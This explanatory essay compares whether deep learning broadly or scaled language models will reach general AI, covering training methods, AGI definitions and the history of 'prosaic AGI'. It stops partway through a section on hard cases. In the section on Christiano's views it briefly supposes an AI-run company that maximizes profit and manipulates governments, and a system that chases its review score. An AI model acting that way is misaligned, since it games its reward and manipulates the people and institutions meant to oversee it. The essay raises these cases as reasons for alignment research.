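# Will deep learning reach general AI, or will scaled language models? Two theses compared

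## What deep learning, language models and general AI are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or general AI) is AI that matches people across nearly all cognitive work. Many researchers expect it to come from deep learning, an existing method that trains neural networks with many layers on large amounts of data. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, are the best known of deep learning's many products. People who agree that deep learning will reach general AI still disagree, sometimes sharply, about whether language models will. Their disagreement centers on what language models learn from and how they learn.

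### Neural networks and gradient descent

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine which output it gives for each input. For example, the input might be a photograph, encoded as a list of pixel values, and the output a number representing a label such as "cat". A training procedure finds the weights from examples, so programmers don't choose them. Hanada (2026) remarks in *Deep Learning for Physicists* that this is conceptually no different from fitting a line to data points.

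So take a line. A program has to predict the price of apples from their weight, and it has two receipts: one kilogram for £2 and two kilograms for £4. Its prediction is *w* times the weight, where *w* is the only parameter and starts at 0. The loss is a single number for how wrong the predictions are, here half the average squared error, which comes to 5. The gradient is the slope of the loss as *w* changes. At *w* = 0 it is −5, so a larger *w* would mean a smaller loss. Gradient descent moves the parameter a little way against the slope:

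new *w* = old *w* − (learning rate × gradient)

With a learning rate of 0.1, *w* goes from 0 to 0.5 and the loss drops from 5 to 2.81. The slope there is −3.75, so the next step takes *w* to 0.875 and the loss to 1.58. Each step closes a quarter of the remaining distance to the right answer, £2 a kilogram, and after twenty steps *w* is 1.99. The learning rate has to be small because at a rate of 1, *w* would go to 5, then to −2.5, and get further from the answer with each step. Hanada compares the procedure to letting a ball roll a little way on dark, hilly ground, stopping it, and letting it roll again. The ball ends in a dip, which may not be the lowest one.

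A real network has many parameters and a more flexible shape than a line. Each of its units, or neurons, multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function, such as one that returns 1 for a positive sum and 0 otherwise. The nonlinearity is what makes layers worth having: without it, as Hanada shows by multiplying out the terms, two layers reduce to one. With it, a second layer adds something new. No single neuron of this kind can compute "A or B, but not both". Three can, if the first returns 1 for "A or B", the second returns 1 for "not both", and the third returns 1 only when the first two do. (In practice networks use functions less abrupt than this step, because a flat step has no slope to descend.)

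*The Mathematics of Artificial Intelligence* (Peyré, 2025) sets out two mathematical facts behind the confidence in this method. The first is that an algorithm called backpropagation, which works backwards through the layers, finds the slopes for all the parameters with roughly as much computation as running the network itself. Working out each slope separately would multiply that computation by the number of parameters, which is impractical with billions of them. The second is an old theorem that a two-layer network with enough neurons can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as one likes. The theorem doesn't prove that deep learning can reach general AI, because it doesn't specify how many neurons are needed or show that gradient descent would find the right weights from the available data. Peyré describes the theory of gradient descent in deep networks as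 still largely unresolved, so the case for deep learning rests on its record in practice.

### The making of a language model

A language model reads and writes tokens, units from a fixed vocabulary that are often fragments of words. The five larger of the six language models in the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, share a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. The amount of text a token covers varies between models. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose tokens can each span several words. It was trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but the same training text would have come to more than 15 trillion under any of the other schemes compared in the paper. Token counts from different laboratories are therefore only roughly comparable.

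The first stage, pretraining, accounts for most of the computation. The network receives a stretch of text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, so a probability of 25 per cent gives a loss of 1.39 and 50 per cent gives 0.69. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights, as it adjusted the price of apples. Peyré writes the two problems in the same form, but in practice pretraining doesn't need anyone to label the data, because the correct answer is the next token in the text. K2-Horizon's largest model was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens of web pages, code, mathematics, scientific writing and other text, much of it synthetic. Lowering the loss on such varied text takes more than grammar; for example, a network predicts the end of a worked sum better if its weights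 somehow encode arithmetic.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. In this type of network, each token's internal representation draws on those of earlier tokens, in proportions that the network learns. The model writes one token at a time, appending each to the text before producing the next.

A pretrained language model is good at continuing documents but not especially likely to answer questions. Developers therefore train it further, partly on demonstrations of good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system based on the outcomes of its actions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes two varieties. One, reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards the outputs that people prefer. Typically, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict their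 choices, and developers train the language model to get high scores from that network. This greatly improves tone and helpfulness, but the quality of the reward is limited by the quality of the human judgments.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a check, such as whether a program passes its tests or a final number is correct. The K2 Team trains copies of the model separately in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acts in an environment such as a sandboxed computer or a search engine, a verifier scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merges the copies into one model and finishes with a round of training on demonstrations. Pretraining teaches a model to predict the text of existing documents, but this method rewards any approach that passes the check, including one that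 no document describes. The common description of language models as imitators of text therefore fits only part of how developers now train them.

The later stages still depend on the first. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model whose developers started with an existing language model, Kimi K2.5, and trained it further to predict the next token in code before using reinforcement learning. In experiments with a smaller model, they found that more of this extra pretraining led to better performance after reinforcement learning.

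Training on checkable problems has produced reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before answering. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning answered "sugar cube" and argued for it. A reasoning model compared a pencil, coffee beans and a candle with the clues and settled on the coffee bean.

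An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. The model writes a command, such as one to run a program or open a web page. Ordinary software executes the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the model uses it to write the next command. Developers call the surrounding software scaffolding. Agents that run for hours keep notes in files because the input has a maximum length and the weights normally stay fixed while the agent works. K2-Horizon's models were trained on inputs of up to 512,000 tokens, and their training data included records of agents at work well before reinforcement learning began.

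### What "scaling" covers

"Scaling" once meant mainly training bigger networks on more text. It now covers four quantities: the number of parameters, the amount of data, the computation spent on training, and the computation spent on each answer. A model can have more of one and less of another. K2-Horizon's largest model has about 379 billion parameters, but it routes each token through a few of its sub-networks and so uses only about 24 billion at a time. A common rule of thumb puts training at six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ operations for its pretraining. The family's 32-billion-parameter model has less than a tenth as many parameters in total, but it uses all of them on every token and was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens. By the same rule, its pretraining took about twice as much computation as the larger model's.

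Computation at answer time is the newest of the four. A model can use more of it by writing a longer chain of thought, making several attempts and choosing among them, or running longer as an agent. According to the International AI Safety Report, earlier capability gains came largely from size and data, but gains since the start of 2025 have come increasingly from computation at answer time and from training after pretraining. Someone who expects scaled language models to reach general AI is therefore counting on these two sources as well as on larger networks and more training text.

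### Deep learning without language

The basic methods of deep learning do not require text. Gradient descent with different data and a different loss can produce a system quite unlike a chatbot.

MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, learned a predictive model of each game and chooses moves by searching ahead through that model. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) discusses it alongside Genie, a video predictor that learned from unlabelled footage. Genie learned a set of hidden "actions" that account for the changes between frames, which let a user steer the video it generates. AlphaFold 3 takes descriptions of proteins and other molecules and predicts their three-dimensional structure. Image generators commonly learn to remove noise from pictures. Peyré shows that the loss they use has the same general form as the others.

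A language model is a model trained mainly to predict the next token of text. The type of network does not distinguish language models from other deep learning models, since transformers now generate images as well as text.

### What counts as general AI

In September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who heads the largest AI chipmaker, Nvidia, declared that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". The consultancy Forrester recounts the exchange in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* and sides with Huang, based on its own definition. Without an agreed definition of general AI, the question of which method will reach it has no answer.

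By then Marcus had helped to write a definition. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AI to match "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten equally weighted areas, drawing on a century of human intelligence testing. GPT-5, a 2025 model long since overtaken, scored 57 per cent overall, with full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new long-term memories. Under a definition like this, excellent results in one field, however many, are not enough for general AI.

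*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) also lists ten faculties, though a different ten, and proposes ranking each system against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. How high a system must rank to count as general AI remains open. Years of progress might separate a system above the median in all ten faculties, which matches at least half of the sample, from one at the 99th percentile in all ten, which matches almost anyone in it.

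Two of their decisions are also useful for comparing methods. They judge a system only by what it accomplishes, not how. A definition that required, say, an internal model of physics would settle the argument about language models in advance. They also test the whole system, including its built-in tools, which is fair to language models as people now use them. They concede that a model's apparent intelligence then depends partly on the software around it.

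It is harder to decide whether general AI should include physical skill. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skill because they consider it a matter of sensors and actuators, not of the mind. Burnell and colleagues list motor movements among the outputs a general system should produce. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that excluding physical tasks such as locomotion shows that definitions of this type are not general at all, and doubts that human cognition is general either. The objection to the word "general" is reasonable, but "cognitive work" still describes a real and very large class of activity, including most of what people do at desks and in meetings. A system that could do nearly all of it would transform the economy even without physical skill. The working definition therefore remains the ability to do nearly all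 cognitive work, by any mechanism and with tools allowed. Physical skill is an additional requirement that would make general AI considerably harder to reach for a system trained on text.

### The broad and the narrow thesis

The broad thesis is that neural networks trained by gradient descent will reach general AI, whatever data and objective they turn out to need. The narrow thesis is that scaled language models, with the additions already in use, will reach it.

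Anyone who accepts the narrow thesis has to accept the broad one, because language models are neural networks trained by gradient descent. But someone can believe that this kind of training can produce general intelligence and still think that text is the wrong starting point. Zhu, who is hopeful about language models, acknowledges that ordinary pretraining on text does not guarantee reliable predictions when an agent does something unfamiliar or has to look many steps ahead. If that weakness persists through all the later stages of training, the data and the objective are at fault, and the remedy could be another neural network that learns from video or from the results of its own actions. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his part in creating deep learning, has argued for years that this weakness will persist.

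## How "prosaic AGI" came to mean language models instead of reinforcement-learning agents

The split between the broad and narrow theses is fairly recent. Ten years ago, people who expected general AI to come from existing methods mostly pictured agents that learn by trial and error, and gave little thought to language models.

### Christiano's essay of 2016

In a November 2016 essay, Paul Christiano, then finishing a doctorate in learning theory, named this expectation "prosaic" AGI. Such a system would replicate human behaviour without revealing "any fundamentally new ideas about the nature of intelligence" or turning up any "unknown unknowns". Researchers might still have many open questions, such as which network design trains best, but they would know in advance what those questions were.

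Christiano also sketched how such a system might work. A large neural network would supply "fast" cognition, roughly the judgements people make without deliberating. Adding simple mechanisms such as short-term memory, long-term memory and attention would complete a human-level architecture. Some variant of reinforcement learning would then train it, perhaps combined with imitation of people or a learned model of the environment. Christiano thought reinforcement learning even more likely for a superhuman version, because taking other methods past human performance would require new ideas. Reinforcement learning rewards results, such as winning, so it doesn't need superhuman examples to copy, which people can't provide.

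He put the chance that people will build prosaic AGI at more than 10 per cent. If prosaic AGI was possible, he saw a "significant chance" of broadly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years, or between late 2026 and late 2036. As a rough check on these loose estimates, he suggested that someone forced in 1990 to write down how general AI might work could easily have put 10 to 20 per cent on the same cluster of methods.

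Christiano works on alignment, the problem of building AI that tries to do what people want. He coined the term to answer the objection that it is too early to start this work because nobody knows what general AI will look like. If existing methods are enough to build it, researchers already know roughly what it will look like and can start now.

Many details would remain unknown, but Christiano argued that this uncertainty reduces the value of alignment work by only a limited factor. Suppose the right approach to alignment depends entirely on which of several designs succeeds, and the most likely design has a one in four chance. Researchers who work on that design will be right a quarter of the time, so knowing the answer in advance would make their work at most four times as productive. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the probability of the most likely option. Christiano expected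 it to be small because the details most likely to matter are large architectural choices, and there aren't many of those. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work is worth about ten times as much if AI arrives within 15 years as it is if AI arrives later, and known methods are most likely to be responsible if it arrives early.

### How much of the argument needs only the broad thesis

In a 2018 interview, Christiano reduced the assumption to a black box that takes inputs, produces outputs, receives a score and adjusts itself to score better. Its builders might find it very different from the systems of 2018, but an alignment researcher wouldn't need to care. A Go program, a language model and a network that predicts video all fit that description. Nearly all of the case for starting alignment research early therefore needs only a decent chance that the broad thesis is true.

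The danger that the essay describes depends on training by reward. Christiano wrote that nobody knew how to make reinforcement learning carry out human wishes rather than maximize "some concrete and easily-calculated reward signal". His example was an automated company that maximizes profit, outcompetes human firms and manipulates governments. A network that only predicted text could be just as prosaic without raising the problem in the same form.

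His argument that existing methods could reach general AI didn't depend on language either. Evolution produced human intelligence by varying genomes at random and keeping what worked, so a similarly crude search should succeed with enough computation. He put the amount needed very roughly at 20 orders of magnitude more than the machine-learning experiments of the day used. It was unclear how much of that gap money, faster hardware and better algorithms would close. A sceptic can reply that evolution also had a whole planet as its environment. Christiano answered that most of the complexity that mattered came from other organisms, which a simulation with many agents would include anyway. That answer is plausible but hard to check. The argument also assumes that gradient descent searches at least as well as evolution does.

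### Agents that played games, 2016 to 2019

The most impressive learning systems of those years played games. AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi in 2017 by playing against itself, with no human games to study. In 2019, OpenAI's agents beat the reigning world champions at the video game Dota 2. These results made it natural to imagine general AI as a similar agent trained in a richer environment.

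Alignment researchers did imagine prosaic AGI as a reinforcement-learning agent. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), whose lead author was Jan Leike, used reinforcement learning to frame the question of how to "create agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It proposed learning a reward function from the user's feedback and then training an agent to maximize it. Christiano, Leike and others had tried the idea the year before on a simulated robot whose network processed no language. They taught it to do a backflip using about 900 human judgements of which of two video clips looked better.

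"Prosaic AI" remained a loose term. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* describes it only as AI that "looks like current AI systems". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley also took up the idea. Its 2016 talk *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* presented a research agenda for the case in which future general AI shares many qualities with the machine learning of the day. MIRI became the best-known critic of Christiano's programme, but by his account they disagreed mostly about safety. MIRI's researchers thought that aligning a prosaic system was probably hopeless. They were also less impressed than he was by the efficiency of current methods, though he considered that a much smaller difference. For years, the argument about prosaic AGI was therefore largely about whether people could control it, and the question of which prosaic method would produce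 it received less attention.

### GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis, 2020

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained only to predict the next token, yet it could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after seeing a few examples in its input, with no change to its weights.

The essayist Gwern Branwen drew the boldest conclusion in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written the same month. The essay distinguished a weak and a strong version of the hypothesis. In the weak version, computation matters mainly because it helps researchers find the right algorithms, which they must still invent as if rebuilding the brain one module at a time. In the strong version, once researchers have a network design that scales and applies to almost anything, they only need to train bigger networks on more data and tasks. Sophisticated behaviour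 then appears because it is the easiest way to do well on all of them. Branwen's main evidence was GPT-3, because the better a network predicts text, the more any further improvement depends on knowledge or reasoning.

Branwen stated the strong scaling hypothesis as a claim about neural networks in general, one that applies equally to video or games. Many people have since read the hypothesis as a claim about language models. GPT-3 made text look like the easiest place to test it, because the internet already held a huge amount of varied text and no one had to build an environment. The narrow thesis came from that convenience as much as from any argument that language is special.

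Alignment writers shifted gradually from reinforcement-learning agents to language models. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020), dated one day after the GPT-3 paper, compared plans for safety "under the current machine learning paradigm." These included both a plan to train agents by reinforcement learning and inspect them with transparency tools, and a plan called microscope AI, which trains a network only to predict and has people study what it learned, so that the network never acts.

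Some people also used the term more strictly. The forum post *Thoughts on the Feasibility of Prosaic AGI Alignment?* describes prosaic AGI as "achieved by scaling existing architectures with more compute and better hardware". Christiano's definition ruled out new ideas about how intelligence works but allowed new architectures, which this one excludes. Applied in 2016, the stricter definition would have ruled out the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017, and with it nearly every language model in use today.

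In another forum discussion, with GPT-3 as the reference point, a commenter imagined superintelligence as "multimodal GPT-17" plus reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning was now an addition to a language model that had been extended to images and other data.

### "Reward is enough", 2021

*Reward Is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, gave the older view its fullest statement just as that view was losing favor. It proposed that the goal of maximizing reward is enough to produce all the abilities people associate with intelligence. Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, and Sutton had co-written the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

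"Reward Is Enough" gives the example of a squirrel that maximizes the food it eats. To do this, the squirrel has to recognize nuts, move well, remember where it buried them and cope with rivals. It needs no separate objective for perception or memory, because each helps it to eat. The paper argues that a sufficiently capable agent in a sufficiently rich environment would likewise acquire language and social understanding wherever these increase its reward. It also doubts that learning to predict a large body of text would be enough to produce all of linguistic ability, since people use language to get things done, in particular situations, alongside other kinds of action.

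The hypothesis is attractive as a theory of what intelligence is for, but much weaker as a forecast because it doesn't say how long the learning would take. An agent might need language to earn more reward and still never learn it in any feasible amount of experience. The paper offers no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need. LeCun rejected the claim, partly because he thinks a reward signal carries too little information to teach an agent most of what it needs to know. The hypothesis also doesn't specify what is inside the agent, so someone could accept it and reject the broad thesis.

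By December 2021, Christiano himself had moved to language models. Filan (2021), interviewing him that month for a podcast on AI safety research, introduced him as someone who had run OpenAI's language-model alignment team. But Christiano still gave the same account of how such systems could go wrong. The interview's running example is an employee who cares only about good performance reviews, which describes a system selected for its score.

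### After ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was a language model trained further by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a later version of the method that had taught the simulated robot to do a backflip. From then on, most people took "current AI systems" to mean chatbots, so "prosaic", a word defined by current systems, came to refer to language models.

The change also affected the main gap Christiano had identified in his 2016 essay, the lack of a system that could interpret what people mean. In July 2023, *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* described the basic solution to alignment as connecting known reinforcement-learning algorithms to "a natural language system which can interpret what we mean". The post acknowledges that this plan relies on the network's learned concepts of alignment and morality being very accurate, so much of the problem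 remained in a different form.

Leike's focus shifted in a similar way. The paper he led in 2018 started from agents in an environment. Five years later, in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) asked him what a "human-level" AI alignment researcher would mean, given that AI is rarely human-level at any one thing. Filan's example was GPT-4, which knew more facts than any person but was poor at arithmetic.

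Christiano's timelines also shortened over this period. In the 2021 interview he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that within 10 years AI would do most of what people do, much faster, and begin taking over most jobs. He gave about 25 per cent for 20 years and 50 per cent for 40. In a later interview, *Paul Christiano*, he gave 15 per cent by 2030 and 40 per cent by 2040. The two interviews may not use the same milestone, so the size of the shift is uncertain. None of these figures updates the 10 per cent estimate from 2016, which was about a method rather than a date.

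### A word that needs a date

From 2024, developers put much more effort into training language models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The old vocabulary was an awkward fit for the resulting reasoning models. In December 2025 a writer on the forum LessWrong asked for a shorter name for "prosaic AI systems". One reply defined them as systems that scale up existing deep learning techniques without novel architectural insights. Another objected that under any such definition, techniques become prosaic "as soon as those techniques stop being new and shiny", and half-seriously suggested adding a timestamp, as in "2025!Prosaic AI". The original writer was not satisfied, because the term would still not describe how the models work.

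The complaint is a good one. If "existing methods" means whatever methods exist when someone makes the claim, the claim's meaning changes from year to year. It becomes trivial by the day before general AI arrives, when developers will presumably have most of the methods they need. Someone who made the claim in 2016 and someone who makes it in 2026 could also both say they were right, even if only one of them had predicted which methods would work.

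By Christiano's standard, someone in 2016 could have called reasoning models prosaic, because next-token prediction, attention and reinforcement learning were all familiar then and only the combination and the scale would have been new. The models would not have qualified under the standard of existing architectures, because transformers did not exist yet. Today they meet both standards.

This affects the broad thesis less, because it names a method, gradient descent on neural networks, that has stayed the same since well before 2016. The narrow thesis allows language models "additions already in use", and that list grows, so the thesis needs a date to be worth arguing about. As of December 2026, the list includes reinforcement learning from human preferences and from automatic checks, long chains of thought, tools, and notes that an agent keeps in files. It doesn't include, for instance,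 continual updates to a model's own weights as it works. If general AI turns out to need that, the narrow thesis as dated here will have been wrong, even if everyone calls the method prosaic by then.

### Whether the return of reinforcement learning restores the 2016 picture

It does so only in part. Reward is again an important source of new ability, for the reason Christiano gave, and agents again act in environments. Gwern's *'RL scaling' directory* lists a 2025 report on start-ups that build replicas of Amazon and Gmail so that AI agents can practise using them. These replicas are the closest equivalent to a game for training agents to do office work.

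But AlphaZero began with random weights, and these agents don't. *Two steps to AGI* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that explains why. If an agent receives a single reward for success and nothing otherwise, the number of attempts it needs to learn the task is roughly

1 / (its success rate before training)

If a question's only correct answer is 20 tokens long, a network that picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 250,000 would need about 10¹⁰⁸ attempts to find it, so it would never receive a reward to learn from. A pretrained language model that answers correctly one time in fifty needs about fifty attempts. Self-play avoids this problem in games, because an agent playing a copy of itself wins about half the time from the start, however badly it plays. There is no obvious equivalent of self-play for drafting a contract. In experiments with the coding model Composer 2, more pretraining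 led to better results after reinforcement learning, which is consistent with pretraining making rewards frequent enough to learn from.

Researchers disagree about how much each stage contributes to the final competence. *Foom & Doom 2* argues that the competent behaviour of today's language models comes largely from imitation, whereas that of human brains comes entirely from reinforcement learning, and expects future AI to be like the brain in this respect. In a passage quoted in *the era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, Silver and Sutton suggest that the turn to language models may have "thrown out the baby with the bathwater". Christiano's 2016 sketch did allow for some imitation, but only as one possible aid to an agent that learned mainly from reward. Today's models first learn by imitation, on trillions of tokens, and are then improved using reward.

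Today's environments also differ from the 2016 picture in being built to teach particular skills. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes a supply chain of companies that build environments for skills such as navigating a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Patel objects that people don't have to rehearse every program they might use. If models will soon learn on the job as people do, he argues, this preparation is pointless, and if they won't, general AI isn't close. The dilemma is a little too simple, since practice on enough different programs might itself teach a model to pick up new ones quickly. But it does identify a difference between the two periods. The agents of 2016 were supposed to keep learning from their own experience after developers finished training them, and today's mostly don't.

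## The two theses stated exactly, and the systems that are hard to classify

Giving the narrow thesis a date settles which additions it allows, but not what counts as a language model, what "reach" means, or how much an AI must be able to do to count as general. People who seem to disagree about the future of language models sometimes disagree only about one of these definitions.

### What each thesis holds fixed

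An approach to building AI has five parts: its learning rule, its training objective, its data, its architecture (the layout of the network) and whatever developers add after pretraining. The broad thesis fixes only the learning rule, while the narrow thesis also restricts the other four.

| | Broad thesis | Narrow thesis, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Gradient descent on a many-layered neural network | The same |
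| Training objective | Any | Mainly predicting the next token |
| Data | Any, including video, proteins and the system's own experience | Mainly text |
| Architecture | Any neural network, including ones nobody has invented yet | Any network that can predict tokens, in practice nearly always a transformer |
| Additions after pretraining | Everything the narrow thesis allows, and more | Reinforcement learning from preferences and automatic checks, long chains of thought, tools, notes kept in files |

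"Mainly" is vague, and the vagueness matters more as developers put more effort into reinforcement learning. A cut-off such as half of the computation would be precise but arbitrary. A better test is to imagine removing text prediction and keeping the rest of the training the same. If the system would lose most of its abilities, it is a language model with additions; otherwise, text prediction is the addition. Nobody is likely to run this test on a leading system, because it would mean paying for the training again, but small versions are feasible. The Composer 2 experiments, which varied the amount of pretraining before reinforcement learning, come close to one.

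People also disagree about whether a network that uses tools is still just a network. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes a project called the Program-Aided Language model, in which a language model turns a task into Python code, the code solves it, and the model puts the solution back into words. The article presents this as neurosymbolic AI, which joins neural networks to explicit symbols and rules. But the description fits any language-model agent that writes and runs a program. If the broad thesis required the network to do everything itself while the narrow thesis allowed tools, a language model that reached general AI with the help of a Python interpreter would make the narrow thesis true and the broad thesis false, which is absurd. The broad thesis therefore has to allow every tool that the narrow thesis allows.

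### Why the narrow thesis can never be the more probable one

With that condition in place, every way for the narrow thesis to be true is also a way for the broad thesis to be true. So

P(broad) = P(narrow) + P(broad-only)

where the broad-only position is that neural networks will reach general AI and language models won't. Someone who gives the broad thesis 80 per cent and the narrow thesis 30 per cent is giving the broad-only position 50 per cent. No consistent person can give the narrow thesis more than the broad one. It can feel more probable, because a story with named companies and a familiar product is easier to picture than "some neural network or other", but each added detail can only lower the probability.

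Asking which of the two theses is more likely therefore makes little sense. The three competing possibilities are that the narrow thesis is true, that only the broad thesis is true, and that neural networks won't reach general AI at all.

Evidence also affects the two theses differently. AlphaFold 3 and MuZero are reasons to believe in gradient descent, but they add little support for the narrow thesis, since neither learned by predicting text. A clear failure of language models should reduce anyone's confidence in deep learning, by an amount that depends on how much of that confidence rested on the narrow thesis. If the narrow thesis were ruled out, the person who gave the broad thesis 80 per cent and the narrow one 30 per cent would have 50 points left out of a possible 70, so the broad thesis would fall only to 71 per cent. Someone who also gave the broad thesis 80 per cent, but gave the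 narrow one 70 per cent, would have 10 points left out of 30, and the broad thesis would fall to 33 per cent.

### Three meanings of "will reach"

Suppose the first general AI, built in 2035, is a JEPA (LeCun's joint-embedding predictive architecture). A JEPA predicts the latent representation of an observation, which is the network's internal numerical encoding of it, rather than its pixels or tokens. Two years later, a language model also reaches general AI, and we learn that language models did most of the research that produced the JEPA. Would the narrow thesis be true in this case?

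Whether the thesis that scaled language models will reach general AI was true depends on what "will reach" means. If it means the method is sufficient, the thesis was true, because a language model did become general AI. If it means the method gets there first, the thesis was false. If it means language models can automate the research that finds their successor, the thesis was true in 2035, and would have been even if no language model had ever become general AI.

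The broad thesis, that deep learning is sufficient for general AI, is close to trivial without a limit on resources, because a network with unlimited neurons, data and luck in training could approximate almost anything. The interesting claim is that deep learning is sufficient at a scale developers could afford.

Which method reaches general AI first depends partly on funding. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (February 2026), Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder, LeCun and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv complain that language models and their multimodal relatives now dominate the most advanced "general" AI. They find this understandable, since shared tools and benchmarks create momentum, but think it narrows the search for alternatives. If they are right, language models could reach general AI first even though another method would have been faster with the same funding.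 LeCun could then lose the race and still be right about the method. The reverse is also possible, as in the example.

In the automated-research sense, the narrow thesis can be true while the broad thesis is false in either of the other senses, because language models might discover a successor that isn't a neural network. A comparison therefore has to read both theses in the same sense. For comparing methods, the best reading is sufficiency within a feasible budget. A forecaster will care more about which method comes first and whether today's models can speed up the search for another.

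### How the target changes the verdict

Some people think the narrow thesis has already come true. Four academics at the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in 2026 that human-level AI is here. Johnson, who describes their argument for the university, also mentions an experiment there in which judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. In *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025), published by the research foundation ELLIS Alicante, its co-founder Nuria Oliver defines general AI as having the competence and complexity of human intelligence, "including concepts as difficult as self-awareness". By that definition it is "very far" away, and it isn't obvious what a system would have to do to show that it meets the definition. People can therefore agree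 about what a model can do and still disagree about whether it is general AI, because they define the term differently.

Goldfeder and his co-authors want to abandon the target. They sort existing definitions by whether a system must be able to do tasks immediately or only to learn them, and by which tasks count: all tasks, all important ones, all those people can do, or the important ones among those. They then argue that people aren't general by any strict standard. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, looks good only next to other people and is bad at chess compared with programs that are not especially hard to write. Walking seems easy to people and chess seems hard because evolution prepared them to walk but not to play chess.

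Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, had objected to this view in December 2025. He said LeCun confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. The paper replies that nobody has enough of any of these, and that within real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. That reply is fair, and the same limits are why a claim that neural networks are sufficient must specify a budget. But it does little to weaken a definition that requires AI to match people, because such a definition never required people to be universal.

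The paper also appeals to the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no single learning algorithm is best on every problem. The theorem averages over all possible problems, most of which have no pattern to learn, so it has little bearing on the much smaller set that people care about. General AI as defined here also doesn't have to be the best at anything.

In place of general AI, the paper proposes superhuman adaptable intelligence, which can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't. This standard is higher than general AI in that the system must exceed people rather than match them, but lower in that it may learn each skill when the need arises instead of having them all at once. The paper's slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. The measure of progress is how fast a system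 acquires new skills.

Speed of learning is worth measuring, and lists of fixed tasks do tend to go out of date. But the proposal is still partly open to the paper's own objection to other definitions, that testers would have to work through an ever-growing list of tasks. "Any task humans can do" is just as long a list, and someone has to choose the tasks on which to time the learning. The paper also leaves open which tasks outside the human range count as useful.

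For the narrow thesis, it matters a great deal whether the target is based on what a system can do immediately or on how quickly it masters something new. A language model starts with an enormous range of skills but learns relatively little afterwards, so the first target makes it look better than it is and the second exposes its main gap. LeCun prefers the second, which happens to reward what his preferred systems are meant to be good at. The paper describes world models and latent prediction as promising but, to its credit, says that its target doesn't dictate an architecture.

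A similar disagreement arose over physical skill in July 2026. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, said that AI already beats most people on problems that can be solved on paper. LeCun replied by pointing to robots and cars. Both points can be true, because Wilson's claim covered only part of cognitive work. LeCun's examples included tasks beyond cognitive work, since robots that handle objects need motor skill, which the working definition of general AI leaves out.

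Driving is a better example for LeCun because it takes hardly any dexterity. The difficulty is in seeing what is on the road and predicting what it will do next, which are cognitive abilities by most accounts. A definition of general AI that leaves out physical skill therefore doesn't obviously leave out the ability to anticipate a cyclist. But a system could do nearly all office work without being able to drive, so a failure at driving alone would not show that it falls short of general AI.

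### Six hard cases

The simplest case is a network trained only to predict text, such as the original GPT-3, which is a language model by any definition. Few people now expect this kind of model to reach general AI from more text and parameters alone, and the narrow thesis doesn't require it to. LeCun told the news agency AFP in early 2025 that "just scaling up LLMs" would not produce human-level AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Because he said "just", someone could agree with that sentence and still hold the narrow thesis, which also allows reinforcement learning and tools.

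A reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning also counts as a language model, because it clearly fails the removal test. Without pretraining, it would almost never earn a reward to learn from. The classification doesn't depend on how much computation is spent on reinforcement learning. It would change if developers learned to train such a system from random weights, with text giving it only a small head start. That system might write fluent English and still be closer to AlphaZero than to GPT-3.

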